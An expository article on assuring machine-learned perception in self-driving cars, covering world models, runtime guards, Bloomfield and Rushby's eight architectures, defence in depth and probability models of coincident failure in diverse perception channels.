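# When Diverse Perception Systems Provide Assurance for Machine-Learned World Models

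## World models, perception and the problem of assurance

A self-driving car, a delivery drone or a warehouse robot chooses its actions using a world model, a representation of its surroundings and how they change. Even a cruise control relies on a simple one, since its settings reflect a few equations for how a car responds to the throttle. Autonomous machines, however, must build most of the model while they operate, using machine-learned software to interpret camera images and distance measurements. Nobody can yet prove that this software is accurate, so engineers who want to claim that the machine is safe often add a second perception system with different sensors, training or design. Whether the second system supports that claim depends on how the two systems fail and what the machine does when they disagree.

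Suppose a car is approaching a crossing at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres an hour) when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 30 metres ahead. Neural networks turn data from the car's cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds. The planner, the software that decides when to steer and brake, relies entirely on this list, so it cannot brake for the pedestrian if she is missing from it.

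*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a world model into two parts. The local model records what is where at this moment: the road layout, signs and signals, other road users and their likely intentions. The domain model describes how such things behave, which for a car includes braking, tyre friction and human reaction time. In the example, the local model holds the pedestrian's position and walking speed. The domain model contains the rule that a car braking at deceleration *a* from speed *v* takes *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, here 14²/(2 × 7) = 14 metres on a dry road. Using both, the planner can work out that braking now leaves ample room but braking a second and a half from now does not.

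The machinery is similarly divided into a perception system and an action system. The perception system consists of sensors and the software that interprets them, and it builds the local model. The action system uses both models to choose and carry out manoeuvres.

Engineers know how to check the action side with a guard, a component that checks another's behaviour while the system runs and can override it. An action guard simulates each planned manoeuvre in the local model and rejects any that ends in a collision. Human designers can write its domain model, and its code can be conventional software, which engineers have long known how to assure. But as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If perception misses the pedestrian, the local model contains an empty road and the planner maintains the car's speed. The action guard correctly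 calculates that no listed object lies within stopping distance, so it allows the plan and the car hits her.

Formal safety rules can have the same gap. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example requirement that a car must make an emergency stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road. Under a literal reading, a car satisfies this requirement if it never observes the pedestrian.

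### Assurance and reliability

Assurance is a justified claim that harmful failures will stay below a stated rate, such as one in a million demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to work, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the car's perception system, each pedestrian in its path is a demand, and the system fails if the local model omits or misplaces the pedestrian until it is too late to stop. A probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ means one such failure per thousand pedestrians, or about one a year for a car that encounters three a day.

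Bloomfield and Rushby roughly equate weak assurance with failure rates around 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance with 10⁻⁹. They call the allocation speculative and switch between rates per demand and rates per hour, but the orders of magnitude matter more than the units. Commercial aircraft need strong assurance, with a critical failure no more than about once in a billion hours. Cars may need it as well. The fatal accident rate on American roads is a little over ten per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that the public will want self-driving cars to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. A weakly assured perception system, for which there are reasons for limited confidence but not for claiming a very low failure rate, falls far short of that standard.

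Reliability is how often a system actually fails, whereas assurance concerns what anyone can justifiably claim about that. Suppose a detector misses only one pedestrian in ten million, but its developers have tested it on only twenty thousand. The detector is very reliable, but its developers cannot show this from so few tests. Bloomfield and Rushby grant that much recent work has made AI systems more reliable, but that work has not produced a justified bound on their failures.

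An assurance case is a document that sets out such a justification through a structured set of claims, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that the people who decide to deploy a system must themselves understand its risks well enough to make a valid decision and answer for it, even when the documents are coherent. This requirement is hard to meet for neural networks.

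### Why learned perception resists assurance

Assurance for critical software comes mainly from examining its design. Engineers state what the system must achieve in the world, derive a specification of what the software must do, and show that the code meets the specification and does nothing else of consequence. Testing then adds to the confidence this analysis has already justified. Several of these steps fail when perception is learned.

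Nobody can write the specification, because it would have to state, for every image the camera might produce, whether there is a person in it. If someone could write that down, there would be little need to train a network. Peper and colleagues consider writing logical specifications for neural networks one of the main obstacles in the field. Researchers often verify robustness instead, which means checking that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. This is useful because changes too slight for a person to notice can drastically alter a classifier's output. But robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since a network can be robust while missing a pedestrian in an image and in every slight variant of it.

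The network is also opaque. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs on the training examples are right, and no engineer can read from the weights why one shape counts as a person and another as a shadow. Bloomfield and Rushby note some progress in matching groups of artificial neurons to concepts, but consider it still some way from the understanding that assurance requires.

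Tests cannot supply the missing assurance, because they reach only a fraction of the scenes that a car may meet, and the number of trials needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate is a separate problem. The scenes that matter most are also scarce. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a left turn across traffic in which a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. An empty crossing may be the most likely outcome, but whether the car may accelerate depends on the unlikely event that a pedestrian appears. As scenes grow more complex, such events make up a rapidly shrinking share of any dataset. Confidence scores do not help much either. Engineers can calibrate a network so that the judgements it makes with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten, but calibration cannot recover a hazard that the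 world model cannot represent.

The remaining option is to check perception while the car is driving, as the action guard checks plans. The action guard compares a plan with the local model, but a guard for the local model would have to compare it with the street, and the car's only access to the street is perception. A human annotator can supply the right answer in a laboratory, but there is no independent record of the truth at runtime. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that designers treat the world model as an "assurance boundary", where uncertainty from the sensors needs explicit handling, rather than as unquestionable truth. This is good advice, but it only identifies where the uncertainty lies and does not provide a way to check the model against the street.

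### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two responses to the difficulty. Under the dependability perspective, designers place little trust in learned components and surround them with guards. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they seek to assure the learned components themselves through careful training, analysis, testing and internal restrictions. Approaches can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the learned components.

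The dependability perspective has a precedent, since engineers have already used similar methods to build critical systems around commercial software of uncertain quality. The approach also needs no theory of how a neural network works. Consider a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a given block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can track its position, and a conventional guidance system can take over at the boundary, so the safety claim holds however badly the networks that fly the drone perform. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) state the position most forcefully in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, arguing that engineers should treat learned components as untrusted black boxes and pursue the safe use of AI in preference to safe AI.

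The pedestrian is a harder case than the drone. A guard that protects her has to detect her, and the car needs machine learning precisely to detect people in a street. Designers can fit a backup guard, a simple emergency system engineered conventionally without learned parts, such as a radar-triggered brake. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, think strong assurance is feasible for such a device within narrow limits, for example forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. The device offers nothing outside those limits, and even within them it brakes harshly and may brake when there is no danger, which can cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that many systems need something from both perspectives.

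One argument for the trustworthiness perspective is that if the car must see the pedestrian in any case, better perception helps on every journey, while a guard helps only once something has gone wrong. Another is that mathematical verification could prove that a property holds for every input in a set, which no amount of testing can do.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) is the best current demonstration. Its simulated car must stop before it hits a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, and another turns that estimate and the car's speed into a braking command, twenty times a second. Since nobody has equations for a camera, a generative network replaces it and renders the images the car might see at each distance. The researchers divide the starting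 states, up to 60 metres away and up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. In each cell they first search for a crash by simulation. If they find none, they calculate bounds on the combined behaviour of the three networks and the car, and try to prove that no crash lies within those bounds.

With a greyscale image generator from earlier work, the method settled every cell, proving 6,536 safe and finding a crash in 3,464. The best previous method had left 38 per cent of the cells undecided. With the researchers' own colour generator, the method has settled over 80 per cent. Most of the crashes were unavoidable. Full braking in this benchmark is about 7.9 metres per second squared, and by the stopping-distance formula, roughly three in ten starting states are too fast and too close for any controller to prevent a crash.

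This is a considerable advance, but it is still far from covering the pedestrian at the crossing. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels and come from a simulator. The proof covers the car with the substitute camera, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the substitute to the camera it replaces. Another gap matters more for the pedestrian. Her life depends on whether the network detects that anything is there, but the benchmark always contains an obstacle, so the network only has to estimate how far away it is.

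Peper and colleagues address another weakness, that a proof for one environment may not hold in the next. They use recorded runs to estimate how often perception makes errors of each size, put confidence intervals around those frequencies, and compute the highest probability of an unsafe run that the intervals allow. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that its error frequencies lie within the same intervals. This lets them claim, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. This form of safety claim is attractive because the confidence drops as the new environment departs from the one in which the engineers gathered their data. However, they demonstrate the method on toy problems, a synthetic route-following task and a simulated car that climbs a hill. For an overall confidence figure, they favour the median across all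 states because the minimum is unstable where data are scarce. The median describes ordinary conditions and can overlook states such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

Scale is the other obstacle. In their report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe neural network verification as an open problem. One of the contest's benchmarks covers object detection, which means finding things like pedestrians in an image. It uses a much reduced version of an established detector and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to prove is robustness, meaning that at least one box must still mark the same object after small changes to the image. *LipSSD* (2026), a study of detectors that resist deliberate tampering, judges formal verification not yet applicable to large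 detection models and datasets. The trustworthiness perspective therefore has methods that work on small systems and are improving quickly, but it cannot yet provide a justified failure rate for pedestrian detection in a production car.

### Redundancy and diversity

The car has no record of the true state of the street to check its local model against. A second perception system is appealing because it provides another local model for comparison, which partly makes up for the missing record.

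In engineering, a channel is a complete path from sensors to a local model or a decision that can work without the other channels. Redundancy means having more than one channel. Two identical cameras feeding copies of the same network are redundant, so if a stone cracks one lens, the other camera still works. But if a pedestrian is crouching in a posture missing from the training data, both copies are likely to overlook her. Diversity means building the channels with different sensors, training data, designs or teams so that they fail on different occasions. A lidar channel whose network was trained by another team on other data may detect a solid object where the camera network detects nothing it can classify.

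Perception channels that are built differently may still fail together. If two channels both miss a pedestrian on the same occasion, that is a coincident failure. Their failures are independent if one channel's failure makes the other's no more and no less likely, but this condition may not hold, because some scenes are hard to interpret by any means. Bloomfield and Rushby see little doubt that diverse arrangements are generally more reliable than single channels, but they find it difficult to demonstrate the benefit in a particular case and to estimate its size.

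Diverse perception provides even less assurance if nothing in the car compares the channels' local models. Cross-comparison means checking the local models of different channels against each other, with a defined response to disagreement. Suppose the camera channel's model shows an empty road and the lidar channel's model shows a pedestrian. Without cross-comparison, the conflict goes unnoticed, and the pedestrian's safety depends on which model happens to feed the planner and which the guard. Cross-comparison would alert the car to the conflict but would not show which channel is right. A car that braked at every such alert would stop for the pedestrian, but it would also stop for many false alarms caused by shadows and plastic bags.

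## Architectural analysis: where the second perception system is connected

When a car's lidar channel detects a pedestrian that the camera channel has missed, it can prevent a collision only if its local model reaches a component that controls the brakes. Engineers might connect the lidar channel to the planner, to the guard that checks the planner, or to a merged local model that serves both. Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight such arrangements, which they call architectures, and assess whether anyone could justify a safety claim about each.

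The architectures differ in how many perception systems they have, which models those systems feed, and what can override the planner. An action guard relies on a learned local model, whereas a backup guard has its own conventional sensing, so errors in the learned models do not affect it. The eight architectures follow, with short names added.

| Architecture | Perception and local models | What can override the planner | Verdict |
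|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No guard | One perception system, one model | Nothing | Unassured |
| 2. Backup only | One perception system, one model | Backup guard | Assured by the backup |
| 3. Shared model | One perception system; its model feeds planner and action guard | Action guard | Unassurable |
| 4. Shared model plus backup | As in 3 | Action guard and backup guard | Assured by the backup |
| 5. Separate models | Two diverse perception systems; one model feeds the planner, the other the action guard | Action guard | Unassurable without cross-comparison |
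| 6. Merged model | Two diverse perception systems build one model, which feeds planner and action guard | Action guard | Weakly assured |
| 7. Merged model plus backup | As in 6 | Action guard and backup guard | Assured by the backup |
| 8. Merged model plus several backups | As in 6, with a detector of current driving conditions | Action guard and whichever backup guard suits the conditions | Assured by the backups and the detector |

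A part is unassured if nobody has justified a failure rate for it, and a design is unassurable if its structure leaves no way to justify one. The car may still drive well in either case. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an unassurable architecture may generally behave well, but without a guarantee.

Every design with an assured verdict has a backup guard, and learned perception without one provides weak assurance at best. An "assured" verdict covers only the dangers that the backup can detect and prevent, which is enough for a drone confined to a block of airspace. For a car in traffic, the designers must still justify the backup's coverage and show that its interventions are effective and acceptable.

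### Shared, separate and merged models

In the shared-model design (3), the action guard can reject a plan that brakes too late for the pedestrian, but it uses the planner's local model, so it cannot protect her if perception has missed her. Bloomfield and Rushby make this criticism of several published safety systems for self-driving cars, which check only actions and assume the primary system's local model is correct.

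The separate-model design (5) gives the guard its own perception, using either extra sensors or different software on the same sensor data. The guard's local model can be simpler than the planner's. The planner has to predict where the pedestrian will walk, so its model must identify her as a pedestrian and record which way she is looking. The guard may need only the position of a solid object, with a generous safety margin around it. Bloomfield and Rushby think it would be hard to provide credible assurance that the simpler model is more trustworthy, even though it seems to be.

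In the merged-model design (6), both perception systems contribute to one local model. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this to managing two models, provided that the merging follows sound principles. They favour predictive processing, in which software uses the model to predict sensor data and corrects the model when the predictions fail. Bad merging can cause harm, as it did in the fatal Uber collision of 2018.

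We can see how the designs differ by tracing the pedestrian through each one. We assume the planner works correctly, the camera channel feeds it, and the lidar channel, where there is one, feeds the guard or the merged model.

| Which channel misses her | Shared model (3) | Separate models (5) | Merged model (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Collision | The guard rejects the plan and the car brakes | Depends on the merging rule |
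| Lidar only | Cannot arise, as there is no second channel | The planner brakes and the guard allows it | Depends on the merging rule |
| Both | Cannot arise, as there is no second channel | Collision | Collision |

The effect of the second perception system depends on the merging rule. If a report from either channel is enough to place an object in the merged model, the car hits the pedestrian only when both channels miss her. If both channels must report an object, a single miss removes her from the model, so the second system makes the car more dangerous to her, although it also prevents some false alarms.

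### Testing the verdict on separate models

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the separate-model design in one sentence. They grant that diverse perception could bring some benefit, but argue that without cross-comparison neither local model is assured, so the guard is not assured either and the whole architecture "reduces to 3". They do not analyze the case in which one channel detects the pedestrian and the other misses her. That case counts against their conclusion if the conclusion is meant to describe how often the car hits people.

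When only the camera channel misses the pedestrian, the planner's model shows an empty road and the planner keeps the car at 14 metres per second. The guard's model places her 30 metres ahead. The simulated plan ends in a collision, so the guard rejects it. Since the plan reflects one local model and the guard tests it against another, the veto indirectly compares the two. The shared-model car would have hit her. If the channels sometimes fail on different occasions, the separate-model design should avoid pedestrians more reliably. Earlier in their report, Bloomfield and Rushby also expect different local models for the primary and safety systems to improve safety.

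Even if a second channel makes the system more reliable, developers can't justify claiming the gain without evidence of how often both channels fail together. Suppose they have shown that each channel misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000. Both channels miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million if their failures are independent, but up to once in 1,000 if they always miss the same people. Without evidence about coincident failures, developers can defend only the figure of one in 1,000, which they could have claimed for the shared model with its single channel. In this sense the design does reduce to architecture 3.

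*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart with a safety monitor that used lidar to detect objects in the camera's blind spot and override the main system if one came too close. In a laboratory test with the cart on rollers, the lidar either failed to detect an obstacle in the blind spot or measured its distance poorly, and the testers had to move the obstacle before the lidar triggered the brakes. The problem had not appeared in simulation. One test in a cramped room can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a second sensor can fail in the very situation for which engineers installed it, so they need evidence that it works there.

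A better argument for the verdict than Bloomfield and Rushby's is that a veto reveals an object missing from the planner's model but not one missing from the guard's. Suppose a software update leaves the lidar channel unable to detect pedestrians. The camera channel still detects them, the planner brakes for each one, and the guard has no reason to reject braking on a road its own model shows as empty. The fault could last for months without a warning, while the car depended on the camera channel alone. The car would be worse off than the shared-model car in one respect, because its guard could no longer stop a planner that braked too late for a pedestrian. Cross-comparison would expose the fault at the first pedestrian, because she would be in one local model and missing from the other.

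Cross-comparison also allows a gentler response. After a veto, the planner's model still shows an empty road, so any replacement plan is likely to fail to account for the pedestrian too. The guard therefore needs its own emergency manoeuvre, usually hard braking. If it waits until the last safe moment, it brakes when the car is 14 metres from her, a little over a second after she steps out. Cross-comparison could put her in the planner's model while the car is still 30 metres away, when a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, less than half of full braking, is enough to stop in time.

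To get these benefits, engineers have to decide what the car does when the two systems disagree. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the comparison of a lidar's distance measurement with a stereo camera's as a safety monitor in its own right. The golf cart had both instruments, but as Bloomfield and colleagues explain, a majority vote could not settle a disagreement between two channels, so the designers had to add a third or trust one more than the other. They trusted the lidar's distance as long as the camera network detected a vehicle, and used the stereo camera as a check. This weakens the benefit of diversity, because the car may follow the lidar when the stereo camera is right. If both channels miss the pedestrian, the car has no disagreement to act on.

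The merged-model design is rated higher because building the model requires comparing the two channels. The software has to match the objects that one channel reports with those from the other and respond to each mismatch. Engineers can inspect and test the rule for handling mismatches, and record how often the car uses it. But if one channel's report is enough to place an object in the merged model, the car hits the pedestrian only when both channels miss her, which is also when the separate-model car hits her. Both designs then depend on the same evidence about coincident failures, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence beyond modest confidence. The gap between "unassurable" and "weakly assured" is therefore smaller than the labels suggest. A separate-model design has as good a case for weak assurance as the merged model if its engineers add cross-comparison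 with a defined response to disagreement.

### Defence in depth

Weak assurance is not enough for a car that needs strong assurance, but it can support a smaller claim as part of defence in depth, where each layer of protection can deal with some of the dangers that the others let through.

Bloomfield and Rushby take their example from nuclear power. A control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant's behaviour moves outside a safe envelope, a limitation system brings it back while the plant keeps operating. If the plant still violates safety parameters, a shutdown system starts a safe shutdown. Engineers build all three carefully with conventional software, but only the shutdown system has to guarantee that the plant meets its safety goals. The limitation system differs from the control system in function and construction, so it almost certainly handles some disturbances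 that would otherwise have led to a shutdown. Each shutdown avoided benefits the plant, because emergency shutdowns are disruptive and expensive, and nobody has to prove how many the limitation system prevents.

A car with a merged model and a backup (7) follows the same plan, with the backup guard acting as the shutdown system. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine an object in the road that the primary system classifies as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over. As the car gets close, the backup detects an obstruction of unknown type and brakes hard. A diverse safety system could have detected the obstruction earlier and moved the car into another lane. The diverse system can be useful even if it is wrong about some objects, because the backup is still there when that happens.

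A hypothetical fleet shows how little diversity the safety claim then requires. Its 10,000 cars each meet 1,000 pedestrians a year, or ten million encounters in total. Whenever learned perception misses a pedestrian, the backup guard has to make an emergency stop, and it fails to do so once in 100,000 times.

| Learned perception | Pedestrians missed | Demands on the backup per year | Collisions per year |
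|---|---|---|---|
| One system (architecture 4) | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Two diverse systems, small benefit (architecture 7) | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| Two diverse systems, large benefit (architecture 7) | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The developers can base their safety claim on the first row, which gives one collision in ten years across the fleet. They then need evidence that a single perception system misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, but not about coincident failures. If they expect the second system to reduce the misses tenfold and it only halves them, the fleet makes about 5,000 emergency stops a year instead of the planned 1,000. Passengers will dislike the extra stops and some following drivers may hit a braking car from behind, but the claim about pedestrians still holds.

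This reasoning holds only in conditions the backup was designed for. If one in every 100 missed pedestrians steps out in other conditions, the fleet hits 100 of these people a year with a single perception system, and ten with the large benefit from diversity. Both figures are far larger than the 0.1 collisions in the table, and the backup's low failure rate doesn't reduce either. For these pedestrians, the safety claim depends on diverse perception, which is only weakly assured.

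Gaps of this kind are likely. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, whereas an emergency brake addresses mainly forward collisions. They also cite tests in which the automatic emergency brakes on current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side collisions at intersections. They take seriously the reply that, however an accident begins, a car can do only a few things in the last second, essentially brake or swerve, so a small set of guards might cover most cases. Designers can also change the task so that it doesn't need sophisticated perception, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own isolated track.

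A second difficulty is that better perception changes which pedestrians the backup has to handle. Suppose the second perception system detects 9,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians that the first one missed, and the remaining 1,000 are hard for any sensor to detect, including the backup's radar. The backup's failures may all have been among those 1,000. If so, emergency stops fall tenfold but collisions do not fall, and the backup's failure rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The original claim of one collision in ten years still holds, but the last column of the table is too optimistic.

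*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports a similar effect in simulated tests of a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that could trigger emergency action. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. In some cases, further training even made the controller safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe. The same could happen in the imaginary fleet. If retraining removes 5,000 errors that the backup would have caught and introduces ten that it would miss, perception makes about half as many errors, but the cars hit ten more people a year.

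Retraining can introduce new errors. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorts computer traffic into harmless sessions and attacks, its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously classified correctly. They point out that the same could happen to a camera network that has been compensating for a particular weakness in the lidar. After retraining, the camera network might be better on average but fail in cases where the lidar also fails and the camera network used to succeed. Although they did not test this in a vehicle, the possibility is a good reason for developers to recheck the whole set of layers after every update. It is also a good reason for the backup's assurance to hold for each kind of demand it covers, not just for the average of past demands.

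The layers can also interfere with each other. A primary system may correctly calculate that it can squeeze past a parked van safely, but a backup with cruder sensing could brake hard in response. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the primary system has to allow for the backup's behaviour, even if that means taking a slower route past the van. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together while preserving the differences that make a second layer useful.

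### Choosing among backup guards

A backup guard meant for all conditions has to assume the worst of them. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what this means for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that includes a minimum following distance. The rules offer provable safety, but allowing for the worst variation in vehicles, roads and surroundings can leave a car with far fewer permitted manoeuvres, and in some situations no guarantee is possible. For example, a car that stops in 14 metres on a dry road needs 98 metres if ice limits its braking to 1 metre per second squared, so a guard that always assumed ice would brake for almost everything in a city street.

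Bloomfield and Rushby would instead give the car several backup guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain, or ODD. Bloomfield and Rushby use Koopman and colleagues' term micro-ODD for a much narrower set, which they would choose to suit one way of detecting and responding to danger. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers the emergency brake. On a highway, where a car needs more warning, the guard might use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead, and then slow the car. Covering a narrow set of conditions is easier than covering all of them, so each guard should miss fewer dangers, raise fewer false alarms and intervene less violently.

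Leaving all the guards switched on would lose part of this advantage, because any one of them could raise a false alarm in conditions it was not intended for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives some idea of the size of this loss, though for monitors of a learned vision system that helps aircraft land. It reports a residual hazard of 0.202 without any monitor. Two monitors together, one for operating conditions and one for images unlike the training data, reduced the hazard to 0.127 but increased lost availability from zero to 0.275. Much of that loss comes from false alarms, since the monitor for unfamiliar images may reject an image that the vision system would have interpreted correctly.

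Architecture 8 therefore adds a detector that recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the matching guard. This puts some perception back into the part of the car that has to be assured. In their shorter 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but they think its task is simple enough for the trustworthiness perspective to provide adequate assurance. In their later report, they are more hopeful that a selector could work without machine learning. Distinguishing a highway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian on the street, but mixed conditions are harder to classify. A highway where people are walking between stationary cars fits neither of the two guards in the example.

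A small experiment suggests that selection errors are a practical concern. Bloomfield and colleagues trained one network to classify whether a radio-controlled car was on a straight or a corner, and used its output to choose between two steering networks, each specialised for one kind of track. In early offline tests, this worked significantly better than a single steering network. But the first network sometimes selected the wrong steering network, which reduced steering accuracy.

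In a car with several backup guards, a selector that picks the wrong one could leave the pedestrian unprotected. Suppose the selector in the imaginary fleet picks an unsuitable guard once in every 1,000 demands, and that guard does not stop the car. With 10,000 demands a year, the fleet would hit ten people a year, even if every guard worked perfectly in its own micro-ODD. To keep selection errors from adding more than 0.1 collisions a year, the selector could be wrong at most once in 100,000 demands, the same failure rate that the example requires of the backup guard.

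## Probability theory: shared failures and what testing can show

If a car has no backup guard, its safety depends on how often its perception channels fail together. Suppose the camera and lidar channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their failures are independent, we can multiply the two rates, and both channels will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million.

Multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the channels fail independently, so that the lidar channel would still miss only one in 10,000 of the pedestrians the camera channel misses. If it misses one in ten of them instead, both channels miss one pedestrian in 100,000, a thousand times as many as the product implies. Testing the channels separately cannot show how often both miss the same pedestrian.

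A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, but its failures still arrive at random because nobody knows which image will come next. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) make this argument for ordinary software, which also fails every time it receives an input it cannot handle correctly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) treats a learned sign detector in the same way, defining its failure probability as the long-run share of wrong answers to randomly chosen images. In the worst case, however, such a detector is wrong about every image in a sequence. Twenty frames of the same crouching pedestrian do not give the car twenty independent chances to detect her, so it makes more sense to count the whole encounter as one demand.

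### When some scenes are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, even if the separation is perfect. Early users of duplicated software had hoped that preventing communication between the teams would be enough.

Two coins can be dependent even if neither influences the other. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time, so if they were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is ½ × 0.4² + ½ × 0.6² = 0.26, because the coins share the same condition on every toss.

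For perception, the shared condition is the scene. The difficulty of a scene *x*, written θ(*x*), is the proportion of networks that fail on it, among all those that a development process might have produced with different random starting weights, training data samples and engineers. A scene with a pedestrian in a bright coat at noon has a difficulty close to zero, while one with a pedestrian crouching beside a bin at dusk has a higher difficulty.

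Now draw two networks independently from this population and show them the same scene. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². To get the rates on the road, average over scenes, weighting each by how often the car meets it. If E stands for this average, a single network fails with probability E[θ] and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², which gives Eckhardt and Lee's result:

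P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that independence would give. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every scene the car meets is equally difficult. Two networks from the same process will therefore, on average, fail together more often than the product implies. Eckhardt and Lee point out that low failure rates do not remove the problem, because the departure from independence depends on how much the difficulty varies.

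A small example, in which the car avoids the pedestrian if either channel detects her, shows how large the effect can be.

| Scenes | Share of all scenes | One channel fails | Both channels fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Average over all scenes | 100% | about 0.00011 | about 0.000001 |

The product of the two averages is one coincident failure in 83 million demands. The true rate is one in a million, about 83 times higher. About 91 per cent of each channel's failures happen in the hard scenes. So when the camera channel misses a pedestrian, the scene is probably hard, and the chance that the second channel also misses her rises from 0.011 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The second channel is still well worth having, because it reduces missed pedestrians from one in 9,100 to one in a million.

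*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that deployed machine-learning systems succeed together and fail together more often than independence predicts. It tries to explain this with a two-class model of the same form, in which some cases are harder for every system and the rest are easier. The model is a simplification, since real scenes do not fall neatly into two classes.

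Adding more channels also helps less than it would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee consider a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and calculate how many must take a majority vote to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. Five would be enough if the programs failed independently, but 17 are needed with the variation in difficulty across inputs that they assume. Voting can also increase the failure rate on inputs where most of the programs fail. If 60 per cent of camera networks would overlook a person lying in the road, a majority vote among five chosen at random would overlook her 68 per cent of the time.

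The model explains why failures coincide, but it is hard to use to predict how often they will coincide in a new system. Littlewood and colleagues note that estimating a scene's difficulty would take many independently developed programs, which no real project has. This is easier with neural networks, because engineers can train twenty networks more cheaply than they can hire twenty teams of programmers, then count how many miss each recorded pedestrian. Rare scenes are a greater obstacle. In the example, the hard 1 per cent of scenes accounts for practically all coincident failures, so a test set with too few of them would make the channels look much more independent than they are.

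### When different methods find different scenes hard

A camera network and a lidar network do not come from the same population, and what is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A for the camera channel and θ_B for the lidar channel. In a given scene both channels fail with probability θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*), and averaging over scenes gives:

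P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two channels can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each channel again fails once in 100 times in its own hard 1 per cent of scenes and once in 100,000 times elsewhere, but no scene is hard for both. In 2 per cent of scenes, one channel fails with probability 0.01 and the other with probability 0.00001, so both fail with probability 0.0000001. In the other 98 per cent, both fail with probability 0.0000000001. The overall rate of joint failure is about 0.0000000021, roughly a sixth of the product of the two channels' average failure rates. This advantage disappears quickly as the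 two hard sets overlap.

| Share of the camera's hard scenes that are also hard for lidar | Both channels fail | Compared with the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 480 million | 0.17 times |
| 1% | 1 in 83 million | the same |
| 10% | 1 in 9.8 million | 8 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 41 times |
| All | 1 in 1 million | 83 times |

The product is correct at an overlap of 1 per cent because 1 per cent of all scenes are hard for lidar, and under independence the same proportion of the camera's hard scenes would be hard for lidar too. Independence is a severe requirement. At an overlap of 10 per cent, nine in ten of the camera's hard scenes are not especially hard for lidar. Most engineers would call that substantial diversity, yet the product understates coincident failures by a factor of eight.

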